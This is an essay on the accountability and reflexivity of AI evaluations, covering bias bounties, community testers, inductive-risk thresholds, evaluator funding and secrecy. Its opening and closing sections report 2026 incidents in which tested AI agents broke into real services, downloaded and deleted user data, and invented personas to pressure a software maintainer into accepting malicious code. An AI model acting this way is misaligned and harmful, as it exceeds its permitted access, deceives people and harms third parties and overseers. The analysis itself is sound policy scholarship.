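OpenAI (2026) offered Hugging Face a joint investigation and a place in a programme that gives security teams access to its models for cyber defence. The programme may be useful, but it also introduces Hugging Face to OpenAI's own product. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed OpenAI had meant no harm but wanted more from it. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that he asked for traces, the records of what the agents had done, and for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

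The incident affected other people too. The agents used four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that an executive at Modal Labs confirmed the agents had hacked one of its customers. Hugging Face's users first heard from the company itself, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised them to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, and gave an address for questions. Nobody yet knew who else owed them an apology, so Hugging Face, itself a victim, apologised for the disruption.

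OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models gained access to three organisations' systems, in one case as early as April. Anthropic identified the incidents on July 24 and notified the organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing, and Anthropic began helping them with repairs. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and reported that it had notified all affected parties.

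An organisation cannot ask anyone to explain a break-in it has not noticed. These organisations learned of the break-ins because Anthropic chose to look after another company's test became public, and that publicity was its reason for looking. A duty to check for harm to outsiders would be more dependable than this.

It is also unclear who counts as an affected party. One of Anthropic's models reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and according to the September account, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account covers notice to the organisations, but not to the people in the database. Anthropic may reasonably have left notifying them to the company, which knows its own customers. But someone owes the customers an explanation, and Anthropic is the party that knows what its model did.

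Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, and that its claims about what they believed had been too strong. The organisations had at first received a more reassuring explanation than the evidence supported. Anthropic deserves credit for revising it publicly, and the episode suggests that a duty to explain should continue after the first explanation.

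The AISI case involved individuals more directly. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI says it found no resulting harm. It notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with GitHub to tell the users the model had dealt with. It also contacted other affected parties.

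One of those users was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas whose story Reuters told in an article republished by Carrier Management (2026). Demir had posted a public warning about the code. Two accounts, both run by the agent, contradicted him in detail, and he began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He held firm, and the maintainer rejected the code. AISI later told Demir that he had been arguing with an AI. The article does not mention any offer to him, though one would have been easy to think of because he had been looking for work after more than 20 internship rejections.

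Kim's participants knew what they might see, could leave when they liked, and had a debriefing afterwards. Demir had only a debriefing, if AISI's message counts as one. A psychologist who planned to deceive a student in this way would have needed an ethics board's approval. AISI did not plan to deceive him, so it could hardly have asked for his consent. Its main duty was to keep the test away from people like him. It has accepted that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and it is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring.

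Demir lost only a little time and peace of mind, but in effect did some of AISI's safety work without knowing it. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

All three organisations asked METR for an outside review. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigation's conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR has explained that a thorough investigation would also need the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and some access to training data. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and allows employees to share confidential information.

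These reviews help outsiders judge whether a tester's explanation is true. But the tester decides whether to invite the reviewer, and METR cannot order anyone to pay for damage or to stop a test, as a court can. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a suit arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit is without merit. Whatever its merits, a lawsuit obliges a developer to answer to someone it did not choose, unlike a voluntary review.

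### Who should control the test

A released model can harm far more people than a test can, and most of them will never meet a tester. Some researchers therefore argue that the communities at risk should run evaluations themselves. Queer in AI, an organisation of LGBTQ+ people who work on AI, reached this conclusion after a workshop on bias bounties. In a bias bounty, a company invites the public to find biased or harmful outputs and scores the entries with its own rubric. It may also award prizes. Some of the organisers had entered Twitter's bounty in 2021 and found that its rubric missed common harms to queer people.

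*Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes how nine teams of about three to five people met at an academic conference in 2022, some in person and some online. The organisers had expected help with a better rubric, but many teams questioned whether companies should run bounties at all.

Their objections are mostly about incentives. Finding a harm can expose a company to legal risk, and an audit costs money. Queer users are a small share of most companies' customers, so harms to them will rank low on a rubric that measures severity by the number of people affected. A bounty also usually starts after a system is built, when a company wants to hear how to improve it, but one team pointed out that the right answer may be "you should not be doing this".

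Participants suggested that a trusted third party could run bounties, or that local youth centres could look after the data while companies supplied tools but had no part in governance. They also imagined a coalition of researchers and affected communities in which the communities could veto an AI system entirely. Dennler and colleagues go further and argue that bounties cannot be effective unless communities own them.

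The workshop is weak evidence for such a strong claim. Five teams raised concerns about control, but only two discussed ownership and incentives directly, and one of those two also called bounties a good way to open up the search for bias. A company-run bounty can clearly find some faults, because an entry that shows a chatbot insulting lesbians is just as informative whoever owns the competition. The objection about incentives is stronger for what happens after an entry is submitted, since the company can score it as minor, keep it private or do nothing.

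Community ownership of a bounty would solve only part of this problem, because the community could choose the questions, score the entries and publish the results, but could not repair the model. Dennler and colleagues recognise that companies may not provide access and may even try to block adversarial testing. They also suggest that communities could sustain bounties through mutual aid, helping one another without relying on company money. This would protect their independence, but people with few resources would still be doing work that benefits a rich company. Critics made the same complaint about participatory research in poor countries.

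It may be more practical to divide the powers between the developer and an independent body that includes members of the community. The independent body could score the results and decide whether to publish them, while the developer could pay for the work and have a duty to respond within a fixed time. The developer would still be accountable for the model, since only the developer can change the model. The duty to respond must be set by contract or law, because a developer that had only promised to respond could stop when the results became embarrassing.

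### Who may speak for a community

Under any of these arrangements, someone has to choose the members. Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò's 2020 essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* criticises the habit of deferring to whoever in the room belongs to a marginalised group. Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory, but he objects that social advantages have usually decided who gets into the room, and that the people inside may have little in common with those outside. He uses himself as an example. Colleagues defer to him as a Black philosopher, although he grew up with educational advantages that many Black people lack.

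Táíwò adds that people can use deference to avoid responsibility. A developer who asks one disabled consultant to approve a test, and does whatever she recommends, can later say that the disabled community approved it. This shifts responsibility for the decision onto the consultant, who did not seek it. Táíwò also doubts that suffering reliably teaches people anything, which is consistent with how little evidence there is that affected people judge harm more accurately than others.

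His criticism applies to the Queer in AI workshop, and Dennler and colleagues anticipate much of it. Everyone there was attending an academic conference, spoke English and knew enough about the technology to examine an AI system. Dennler and colleagues all trained mainly as computer scientists, and they warn that the analysis is less likely to reflect the views of people outside these circles. A queer teenager whose school monitors her messages has different problems from a researcher at the workshop, though the researcher may still describe the teenager's problems better than a company would.

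Táíwò would probably accept the reply that perfect representatives do not exist and that waiting for them would leave developers in sole charge, since he does not recommend ignoring the people in the room. He wants people to build institutions that get results for people outside the room. His example is Flint, Michigan, where officials dismissed complaints about contaminated water and residents worked with scientists who measured the lead. To get clean water, the residents needed accurate measurements and enough pressure on the government, and deference from sympathetic listeners would not have provided either.

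Accountability fits this approach better than deference. A developer who is accountable to a group has to give reasons and respond to objections, but it can reject an objection the evidence does not support. Who raises the objection also matters less. If a complaint that a model misreads sign-language videos is correct, the developer should fix the model whether the complaint came from a charity's director or a teenager. Representatives matter more when the group has to make a choice, such as whether to accept a risk in return for a useful service. For those choices, an organisation whose members can vote out its leaders has a better claim to speak for the group than a consultant the developer selected.

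Community projects need some accountability too. Dennler and colleagues obtained participants' consent and gave them a code of conduct, but did not seek approval from an ethics board because it would have been difficult to get in every country and institution involved. The conference's workshop chairs reviewed the proposal instead. That review may have been adequate for a discussion among colleagues, but if a community organisation began to collect accounts of abuse from thousands of people, those people would need someone outside the organisation to complain to.

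### When affected people want different things

Queer participants in the workshop disagreed about fairly basic matters. One team noted that some people find it affirming to link their identity to a recognised gender category, while others find the categories oppressive. Some wanted more visibility, but others feared it would attract harassment. One proposed safeguard for young participants was parental consent, but another team feared that taking part could out people against their will. Asking for parental consent could itself out a teenager who has not told her parents.

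Software can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving people a choice. A customisable gender field, discussed at the workshop, lets one person write a detailed description and another leave the field blank. Other decisions have to be the same for everyone. Suppose a strict filter blocks 90 of every 100 abusive uses of a slur, but also 40 of every 100 friendly uses by people who have reclaimed the word. A looser filter blocks 60 of the abusive uses and 10 of the friendly ones. Some members of the group will prefer the strict filter because it protects them more, and others the looser one because it leaves them freer to use the word. Evaluators cannot settle by measurement which filter is better.

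The developer still has to choose, and it is accountable for how it does so. It can report both error rates for the group and explain why it gave more weight to one. It can also commit to reviewing the choice if, say, complaints about blocked posts rise above a stated level. Members who lose the argument then know what evidence would prompt a review. A veto would work badly here because each side could block the other's preferred filter. Vetoes seem better suited to cases where one group bears almost all the risk, as when a researcher wants to collect recordings from a small language community.

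Wylie's phrase about people whom research affects is also very broad. It includes harassers, for example, who are affected by a filter that stops harassment. The guideline is more workable if it covers only people who are harmed, and if losing the means to abuse someone does not count as a harm. Hard cases remain. A safety test that leads a model to refuse questions about explosives may protect the public but frustrate a mining engineer, who has a fair complaint.

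### Participation without power

Critics often describe participation without power as extraction, meaning that an organisation takes people's knowledge and labour and gives them little benefit or control. Dennler and colleagues cite earlier work on "participation washing", in which consultation makes a company look responsible without changing what it does. In their view, participation can even help justify a system that participants would rather stop.

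Lack of control alone does not make participation extractive. Someone who rates chatbot answers for a fair wage, knows what the job involves and can leave has made an ordinary bargain, since few people control the firms they work for. Participation may also benefit people who never took part. If a disabled tester's report leads a developer to correct dangerous cooking advice, blind users are better off even if the tester had no vote on the model's release. Refusing to take part until developers share power would give up these benefits for a reform that might never happen.

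The accusation is more convincing when people contribute to change something that nobody has agreed to change. One participant in the Korean study found the work hurtful, but felt that such wounds had to accumulate for AI to become more ethical. She was attacking a commercial chatbot, and nothing in the study's design obliged the chatbot's developer to act on what she found. The researchers did not hide this, and they ask who benefits from this sort of inclusion. But she was willing to be hurt partly because she hoped for a change that they had no power to make.

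A developer that runs its own exercise can tell people, before they sign up, who will read their findings, which decisions the findings could still affect and when they will hear back. If no result could change the release date, the developer should tell them that too, and some will reasonably decide not to take part.

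## Reflexivity: whether evaluators with declared values can measure accurately

A developer that wants to release a model and a campaign group that wants to stop the release both have reasons to hope for a particular test result. Wylie's guideline on reflexivity asks researchers to examine how such interests affect their work. Researchers can state their premises, analyse how their position affected the results, or change their method in response. These three practices are easy to confuse.

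Suppose a company tests its own hiring model for bias. If the testers write that the company sells the model, they are stating a premise. If they work out that they tried only names common in the United States because most of their customers are there, they are analysing their position. If they add other names and run the test again, they are changing the method. Only the new test improves the measurement, although the first two steps may warn readers not to trust the original test.

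Evaluators who reflect on their values may stop before changing their methods. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) recall an assignment from an introductory data science course in which students removed unusual patients from a set of medical records before modelling insurance risk. A discussion question asked students to consider the people they were dropping and the harm that a worse model might do to those people's groups. The assignment then continued with the reduced data, and an automatic grader left students no way to object. This recollection of one course doesn't show how common such teaching is, but it is a clear example of people analysing a problem and then continuing without addressing it.

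### Strong objectivity and criticism that gets a response

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argues that researchers should study themselves on the same "critical, causal plane" as whatever they investigate. Researchers who ask what caused a pattern in their data should also ask what caused them to look for it. She calls this strong objectivity because she thinks the usual standard, value-neutrality, is too weak.

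Ordinary methods are fairly good at exposing values on which researchers differ. If one scientist wants a drug to work and a rival wants it to fail, the rival will check the first one's figures. Harding argues that nobody has a similar reason to check a value or assumption that all the qualified critics share. Repeating the study doesn't help if the next team shares that value or assumption. For example, two laboratories that test models only in English could confirm each other's results for years without discovering that the models behave worse in Basque.

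Harding thinks the experience of marginalised people is necessary for asking the best research questions, but she does not treat their testimony as the answer. She also acknowledges that some feminist accounts distort race and class. She keeps the word "objectivity" partly because it helps people think about the gap between how a group wants the world to be and how it is.

She also makes two bolder claims. The first is that a fully critical study of scientists is possible only from the perspective of people they have marginalised. Harding allows that outsiders can learn to adopt this perspective, but the claim still seems too strong. An auditor who notices that every prompt is in English has found a shared assumption without needing any particular perspective. The second claim is that values which advance democracy have systematically produced less distorted beliefs than other values. This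 may be true, but showing it would require counting the failures of democratic researchers as well as their successes.

Longino locates objectivity in the research community rather than in the individual researcher. Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* starts from the problem that no amount of data can uniquely determine which theory to choose. Researchers fill the gap with background assumptions, and they find it hard to see their own. In Wylie's summary of Longino's view, a research community is justified in accepting a claim only if it examines the claim from diverse critical perspectives and ensures that the criticism gets "uptake".

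Uptake means responding to criticism in a way that could change the claim, which a developer can do without agreeing with the critic. OpenAI's repair of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's preliminary findings is a very clear case of uptake. On Longino's view, a developer that ignores objections is unfair to the people it has harmed and also has weaker grounds for believing its own results.

Her account leaves many practical questions open. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas asks who belongs in the group that discusses a claim, how diverse it should be, what expertise it needs and what counts as agreement. She does not answer these questions, but notes that scientists who advise regulators already face them whenever they set up a review panel.

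### Whether people with a cause find what they look for

Critics of politically committed research think that its conclusions will be whatever suits the researchers' politics. *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (Anderson 2004) collects several versions of this charge. The sociologist Max Weber held that a scientist who introduces a personal value judgement stops fully understanding the facts. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz worried about wishful thinking. Paul Gross and Norman Levitt expected feminists to reject well-supported theories that conflicted with their politics, and the philosopher Susan Haack expected them to ignore evidence against conclusions they had already reached.

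This could easily happen in AI evaluation. Suppose an organisation campaigns for a law against biased chatbots and builds a benchmark to support its case. Its staff choose the prompts, define harm, recruit judges who share their views and decide when to stop testing. If they prefer the option that seems right to them at each step, the measured rate of harm will gradually rise without anyone lying, and nobody in the organisation has much reason to look for false alarms.

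A developer may dismiss even an accurate result as activism. Wylie reports a similar worry in archaeology, where Marie Louise Stig Sørensen argued that researchers had to distance their work on gender from feminism if established archaeologists were to take it seriously.

Anderson accepts that research that merely confirms the researcher's politics is bad research, but she blames dogmatism, not values. People can hold values and still revise them, as many committed Communists did after living under communism. Her test is whether value judgements "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". Values may guide the questions researchers ask, the concepts they use and the data they collect, as long as the evidence could still lead to an answer they don't want.

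She adds that feminists who believe women should be free from rape have no interest in believing that women already are. This is right, but it does not fully answer the worry that people evaluating AI will find too much harm. Someone who thinks bridges should be safe has no reason to hope that a particular bridge is unsafe, unless they have spent two years campaigning to close it.

Anderson's main example is a 1997 study of divorce by Abigail Stewart and colleagues. The psychologist Judith Wallerstein had treated divorce as a trauma and studied people from a clinic, many of whom were presumably coping badly. Stewart's team were feminists who were unsure at first whether divorce was good or bad for women, and thought it might be both a loss and an opportunity. They found families through court records, followed them over time, and asked about feelings as well as circumstances. About 70% of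 the women judged that their personalities had improved since the divorce. Many had lower incomes but were pleased with their finances because they now controlled the money.

Anderson thinks Wallerstein's mistake was the choice of sample, not the use of a concept that carried a value judgement. Stewart's sample was also imperfect because more mothers than fathers agreed to take part, so the team analysed the two separately. The 70% figure also warrants some caution, because people who have left a marriage have reasons to think well of their decision. But most of the women could have reported no improvement, so the team's values did not determine the result.

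### Applying the test to a harm benchmark

Harm benchmarks are a harder case than research on divorce. "Harm", like "trauma", is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so whoever defines it partly determines the result. If a benchmark counted any mention of medical treatment as harmful to disabled people, nearly every model would fail it, and no evidence about the models could change that.

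DisaBench does better than this, because its raters still judged most responses harmless. It also reports how little they agreed about pity, a finding that people determined to prove a point might have left out.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the definition. A team that keeps only the prompts on which a model has already failed has the same problem as Wallerstein and cannot estimate how often models fail in general. It can still use those prompts to compare two other models, as long as neither was used to select them.

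ModelCitizens counts group members' ratings of harm as correct, so it would fail Anderson's test if anyone cited it to show that members judge harm more accurately than outsiders.

Google's STAR study reported results that did not support its researchers' own prediction about attackers, which is some reassurance that researchers can report unwelcome findings. Silva and Oduro took a more deliberate precaution by specifying in advance which results would count against their expectations. Readers can check the findings against that list instead of having to trust that the researchers kept an open mind.

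Anderson's distinction therefore holds for a harm benchmark, but only if people apply it to each claim separately. The claim that one model gives more demeaning answers than another could be false under almost any reasonable definition of "demeaning". The claim that a quarter of a model's answers are harmful means little without a definition of "harmful", because the figure depends heavily on it. Developers should have to pass the same test, since a company that wants a low figure can fill its benchmark with crude requests that every model refuses.

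### The cost of being wrong

Even a tester with no preferred result needs values to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the seriousness of a mistake should affect how much evidence a scientist demands before accepting a theory. Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, such as recording the data. She compares an emergency room, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with a court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

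A little algebra shows how this works when a tester has to decide whether to flag a model as harmful. Let *p* be the probability that the model is harmful, given the evidence. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed harm, and assume that a correct decision costs nothing. Flagging the model is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − *p*)*F*. Leaving it alone is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of doing nothing is *pM*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

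*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Suppose two testers agree that *p* is 0.3. One thinks a missed harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, so *F* = 1, *M* = 4 and her threshold is 0.2. She flags the model, because flagging has an expected loss of 0.7 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 1.2. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so *F* and *M* are both 1 and his threshold is 0.5. He doesn't flag the model, because doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.3 and flagging still has one of 0.7. Neither has misread the evidence. More testing would lead them to the same decision only if it moved the probability below 0.2 or above 0.5.

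The formula does not specify whose costs to count. Suppose a false alarm costs the developer 1 because it delays a launch, while a missed harm costs users 4 and the developer 0.25 in lost reputation. A developer that counts only its own costs will not flag the model until the probability passes 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If it also counts its users' costs, the threshold falls to about 0.19. But counting more people does not always lower the threshold, because false alarms hurt users too, as when a cautious model won't give a patient a straight answer about her medication.

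The formula is much less useful for catastrophic harms. If a missed harm is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about one in 10,000, and no current test can measure a probability that small. A developer may do better to strengthen its safeguards whenever it cannot rule out the harm, as OpenAI says it has done.

Douglas gives two arguments against having testers simply report the probability and let somebody else weigh the consequences. Following Rudner, she points out that a scientist who estimates a probability must still judge whether the estimate is reliable enough to report, and that this judgement also depends on the consequences of being wrong. She also argues that values enter before there is any probability to report, using the example of a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin. Over the next 14 years, three groups re-examined the slides of the rats' livers and reached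 different conclusions about how many had cancer. An industry-sponsored review made dioxin look less dangerous and helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. Someone had to decide how to classify each doubtful slide, and raters have to make similar decisions about doubtful answers from a chatbot.

Douglas's answers show that reporting a probability does not remove values from the work, but a probability is still worth reporting. A reader who cares more about missed harms can apply her own threshold to a figure of 0.3, which she can hardly do if she is told only "not flagged".

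A tester still may not adjust the evidence to suit a cause. Douglas holds that values may affect how much evidence we require but may not replace evidence. A tester who worries about missing a harm may flag a model that scores 0.3, but she must still report the score as 0.3.

### Who makes the tests and who pays for them

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red-teaming. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computing, although one said that it takes a professional to judge instructions for making poison gas.

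Twenty of them treated red-teaming as a search for successful attacks among an enormous number of possible prompts, and focused on the number and range of successful attacks. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content, and measured success against labels fixed in advance. Nineteen tested only single messages, so they would have missed harms that build up over a conversation.

Personal judgement also affected what counted as harm. One participant concentrated on illegal acts because he thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. Another, who was making a dataset about stigmas, kept those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. A third was working abroad and couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his home country. People who reused a dataset usually adopted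 its definition of harm, though one removed 100 prompts because he disagreed with how it labelled copyright violations.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that people's disciplines shaped how they understood the task, but their numbers support this only modestly. They link the content-detection view to a background in natural language processing, yet 14 participants described themselves as experts in that field or in language models, and only two took this view. The interviews also provide little evidence about large developers, since only three participants came from industry. The interviews better support Harding's concern about shared assumptions. The researchers often found that participants had not considered who was at risk, and people with the same training may not notice when a colleague leaves this question out.

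Funding may also limit who can criticise a test. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and, where possible, to the funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators tend to recur across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources and is more concentrated than chance would explain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly describes a few specialised private evaluators and a few government agencies working with developers that take part voluntarily.

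These counts give an afternoon's benchmark run the same weight as a month of expert work, and they depend on what evaluators and funders choose to disclose. They also do not show that money changed any result. Internal testers may even do better work, because they can see more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. The figures matter more on Longino's view of objectivity, because if outside critics are few and some of them need the developer's next contract, an absence of criticism is weak evidence that a test is sound.

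Disclosing this dependence would help readers but would not reduce it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund for outside assessments. A developer could then no longer punish a critical evaluator by ending its contract. Developers as a group would still be paying, so evaluators' independence would depend largely on who controlled the fund.

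### What a reflexive system card would disclose

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators report the context of their evaluations along with the results. A system card written with reflexivity in mind could likewise report the choices that most affect a result. The table contrasts vague disclosures with ones a reader could use.

| Subject | Vague disclosure | Useful disclosure |
|---|---|---|
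| Choice of harms | The developer consulted widely | Harms the team considered and dropped, with reasons |
| Prompts | The number of prompts | Who wrote them, in which languages, and whether anyone removed prompts after seeing results |
| Judges | Trained raters scored the answers | The raters' relevant experience as a group, their instructions, and how often they disagreed |
| Threshold | The remaining risk is acceptable | The estimated probability of harm, the cost given to each kind of mistake, and whose costs the team counted |
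| Money and control | The evaluator is independent | Who paid, who could edit the report, and whether the evaluator relies on the developer for future work |
| Criticism | Thanks to the reviewers | The main objections, the developer's replies, and any change in method |

Judges belong in the table because their own views can affect their verdicts. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* found that image labelers bring their own biases to the work, even though clients often expect them to be as neutral as a computer.

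Much of this is feasible, and METR already discloses its arrangements with Anthropic. Developers will have security and commercial reasons to withhold some details, such as prompts about pathogens. A developer could also fill in the whole table and go on testing as before. The row on criticism is the best safeguard against this, because filling it in requires evidence that an objection led to a change.

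### Statements about the researcher

The most familiar kind of reflexive disclosure is the positionality statement, a short account of how researchers' identities, backgrounds and beliefs may have affected their work. In 2024 the organisers of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, recommended that authors include one, and many more did so. Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025), in *Disclosure without Engagement*, examined every such statement at the conference from 2018 to 2024. They found that authors tended to list aspects of their identity without discussing what difference these made, and that some used identity to excuse choices of method. They also found a notable lack of reflection on working for a company.

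This omission is especially serious in AI evaluation, because a reader usually learns more from knowing that a tester's employer sells the model than from knowing the tester's ethnicity or religion.

The critics who call positionality statements a ritual have a good case. Singh, Dechant and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, reviewed 11 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and surveyed 75 researchers. They found that researchers often see the statements as a box to tick, and they argue that nobody should treat one as a sign of rigour. Boyd (2025), in *QUINTA*, defends reflexivity at every step of data science, but admits that it takes time and can turn into confession or self-righteousness.

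Positionality statements can also expose the people who write them. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) warns that disclosing identity may disproportionately harm marginalised researchers. Schroeder and colleagues worry that readers will use stereotypes to guess what a person from a certain group must think. De Sousa (2024), in *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, found that anonymous review also discourages these statements, presumably because a candid one can reveal who wrote the paper.

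Authors can avoid some of this by describing their training instead of their identity. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues mention their backgrounds in human-computer interaction and critical data studies, and explain that two of them work on online risks to young people, which drew the team's attention to vulnerable users. Readers learn what to watch for and little about anyone's private life. The team could have gone further by naming a finding that a security researcher might have interpreted differently.

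A more philosophical objection is that positionality statements are self-defeating. Wright, a critic of the practice, summarises a paper's argument that if people's positions distort what they see, they also distort how people see themselves. This is a good reason not to rely on self-description, but it does little to weaken strong objectivity or Longino's account, because in both, other people do much of the examining. An outsider can check who paid for a test or who wrote its prompts without trusting the tester's self-knowledge.

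Developers should therefore be required to include information about organisations in a system card, but individuals should decide whether to disclose their personal identity. If a developer reports its raters' backgrounds, it should do so only for groups large enough that nobody can be identified, because in a team of five even a percentage can reveal someone's disability.

### Community evaluators

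Wylie applies reflexivity to feminist researchers as well as to the traditions they criticise, and community evaluators should expect the same scrutiny as developers. An organisation that receives grants for exposing harm has an interest in finding it, much as a developer has an interest in finding little. Some organisers of the Queer in AI workshop had already criticised Twitter's bias bounty, which may have made them more receptive to criticism of bounties in general. Their experience was relevant, and they may well have been right, but readers should know about their earlier criticism.

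DisaBench discloses that its own team took part in the rating. The team could also change its method by asking disabled people who had no part in defining the categories to rate a sample of the same answers. If the new raters found much less harm, the team would learn something about its categories.

Community evaluators can also overlook harms to other people. A group whose members have suffered abuse may reasonably weigh missed harms heavily, but fail to count the harm false alarms do to people outside the group, or to its own members who use a reclaimed word among friends. It should report whose harms it counted, as a developer should, though a volunteer group could reasonably do this on one page.

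A developer and a community group that distrust each other could agree on the prompts and the definition of harm before testing, and each could write down what it expects to find. Judges could then rate the answers without knowing which model produced them. If the two sides accept the results but still disagree about whether to flag the model, they can compare how bad each thinks it would be to flag a safe model or miss a harmful one.

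## Where the guidelines conflict with commercial and security needs

A developer and its critics can agree on a test in advance only if the developer is willing to show the critics its prompts and results. Developers often refuse, sometimes for a good reason, such as the danger of helping a terrorist, and sometimes for a much weaker one, such as the date of a product launch.

A conflict is a matter of principle if following a guideline fully would harm the people it is meant to protect, no matter how much the developer spent. It is a matter of cost if the developer could follow the guideline with more time or money. It is a matter of convenience if the developer would lose only an advantage it has no good claim to, such as being able to hide a poor result.

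| What the developer wants | Guideline it strains most | Kind of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| To keep dangerous findings secret | Accountability | Principle |
| To keep test questions secret | Reflexivity | Cost |
| To bind testers to confidentiality | Accountability | Cost before release, mostly convenience afterwards |
| To release models quickly | Experience | Cost |
| To choose and pay the testers | Reflexivity | Convenience |
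| To avoid written evidence of harm | Relevance | Mostly convenience |
| To serve almost everyone with one model | Accountability | Cost, with a few hard cases |

### How OpenAI uses outside testers

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI recruits outside red-teamers with different professions, languages and home countries, depending on the model. These people find things that employees miss. Red-teamers working on GPT-4o, a model that could speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice.

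OpenAI's employees usually choose the first areas to test because they know most about how the model was made, and outsiders may then narrow or widen the choice. If an outside red-teamer reports an output that no existing policy covers, OpenAI decides whether it counts as a harm and whether to write a new policy. Ahmad and colleagues recognise that this is not enough. They want more work on including the public's views and write that red-teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks".

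A year later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described three further kinds of outside assessment: independent tests, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which experts try a model on tasks from their field. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst that a malicious user could do with the model. The reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The review concerned biological and cyber risks, where secrecy matters most, and OpenAI's response to it is a good example of what Longino calls uptake.

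The outsiders are nearly always technical specialists. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said its o3 model was tested by the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, and two other specialist organisations, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. None represents a community that the model might harm. The list covers only testing for what OpenAI considered key risks, so other people may have tested o3 for other harms.

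### Dangerous findings

If a tester finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a deadly virus, everyone who might catch the virus has an interest in knowing about it. But publishing the prompt would also give it to anyone who wanted to use it. Ahmad and colleagues call this an information hazard.

Developers and security officials can make a strong case against wide access without assuming that community groups are untrustworthy. If each person who knows a secret has an independent chance *p* of leaking it, the chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 0.5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a leak would be about 5% with ten people and 63% with 200. The leak could be accidental, for example through a stolen laptop. A developer can repair a model, but can't take back leaked knowledge of how to grow a virus.

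Honest testers can also do harm by accident, because they often need a version of the model with weaker safeguards to find out what it can do. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had reached real systems during tests by two outside organisations, AISI and the security company Irregular. In AISI's testing, an OpenAI model took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Irregular thought it had cut its test off from the internet, but the name of its invented target happened to match a real website. The model broke into the real site and used login details it found.

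AISI and Irregular are specialists, and volunteers with less training would presumably make more mistakes of this kind. The victim could easily be a small clinic that cannot afford good security. If wider access led to an epidemic or more break-ins, poor and marginalised people would probably bear much of the harm. Accountability to these people cannot require a developer to endanger them, so this conflict is one of principle.

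The security argument for secrecy applies to working instructions, unpatched ways of defeating safeguards, and models with weakened safeguards. Developers also withhold information that nobody could use to make a weapon, such as the harms a team considered and dropped, or the wages of its red-teamers. Most tests for everyday harms need no special access. For example, a blind tester who asks how to cook an egg can use the same model as everyone else. The accidents of 2026 are a reason for better containment, whoever runs the test. They do not show that developers are safer testers than outsiders, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own evaluations.

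### Test questions that everyone knows

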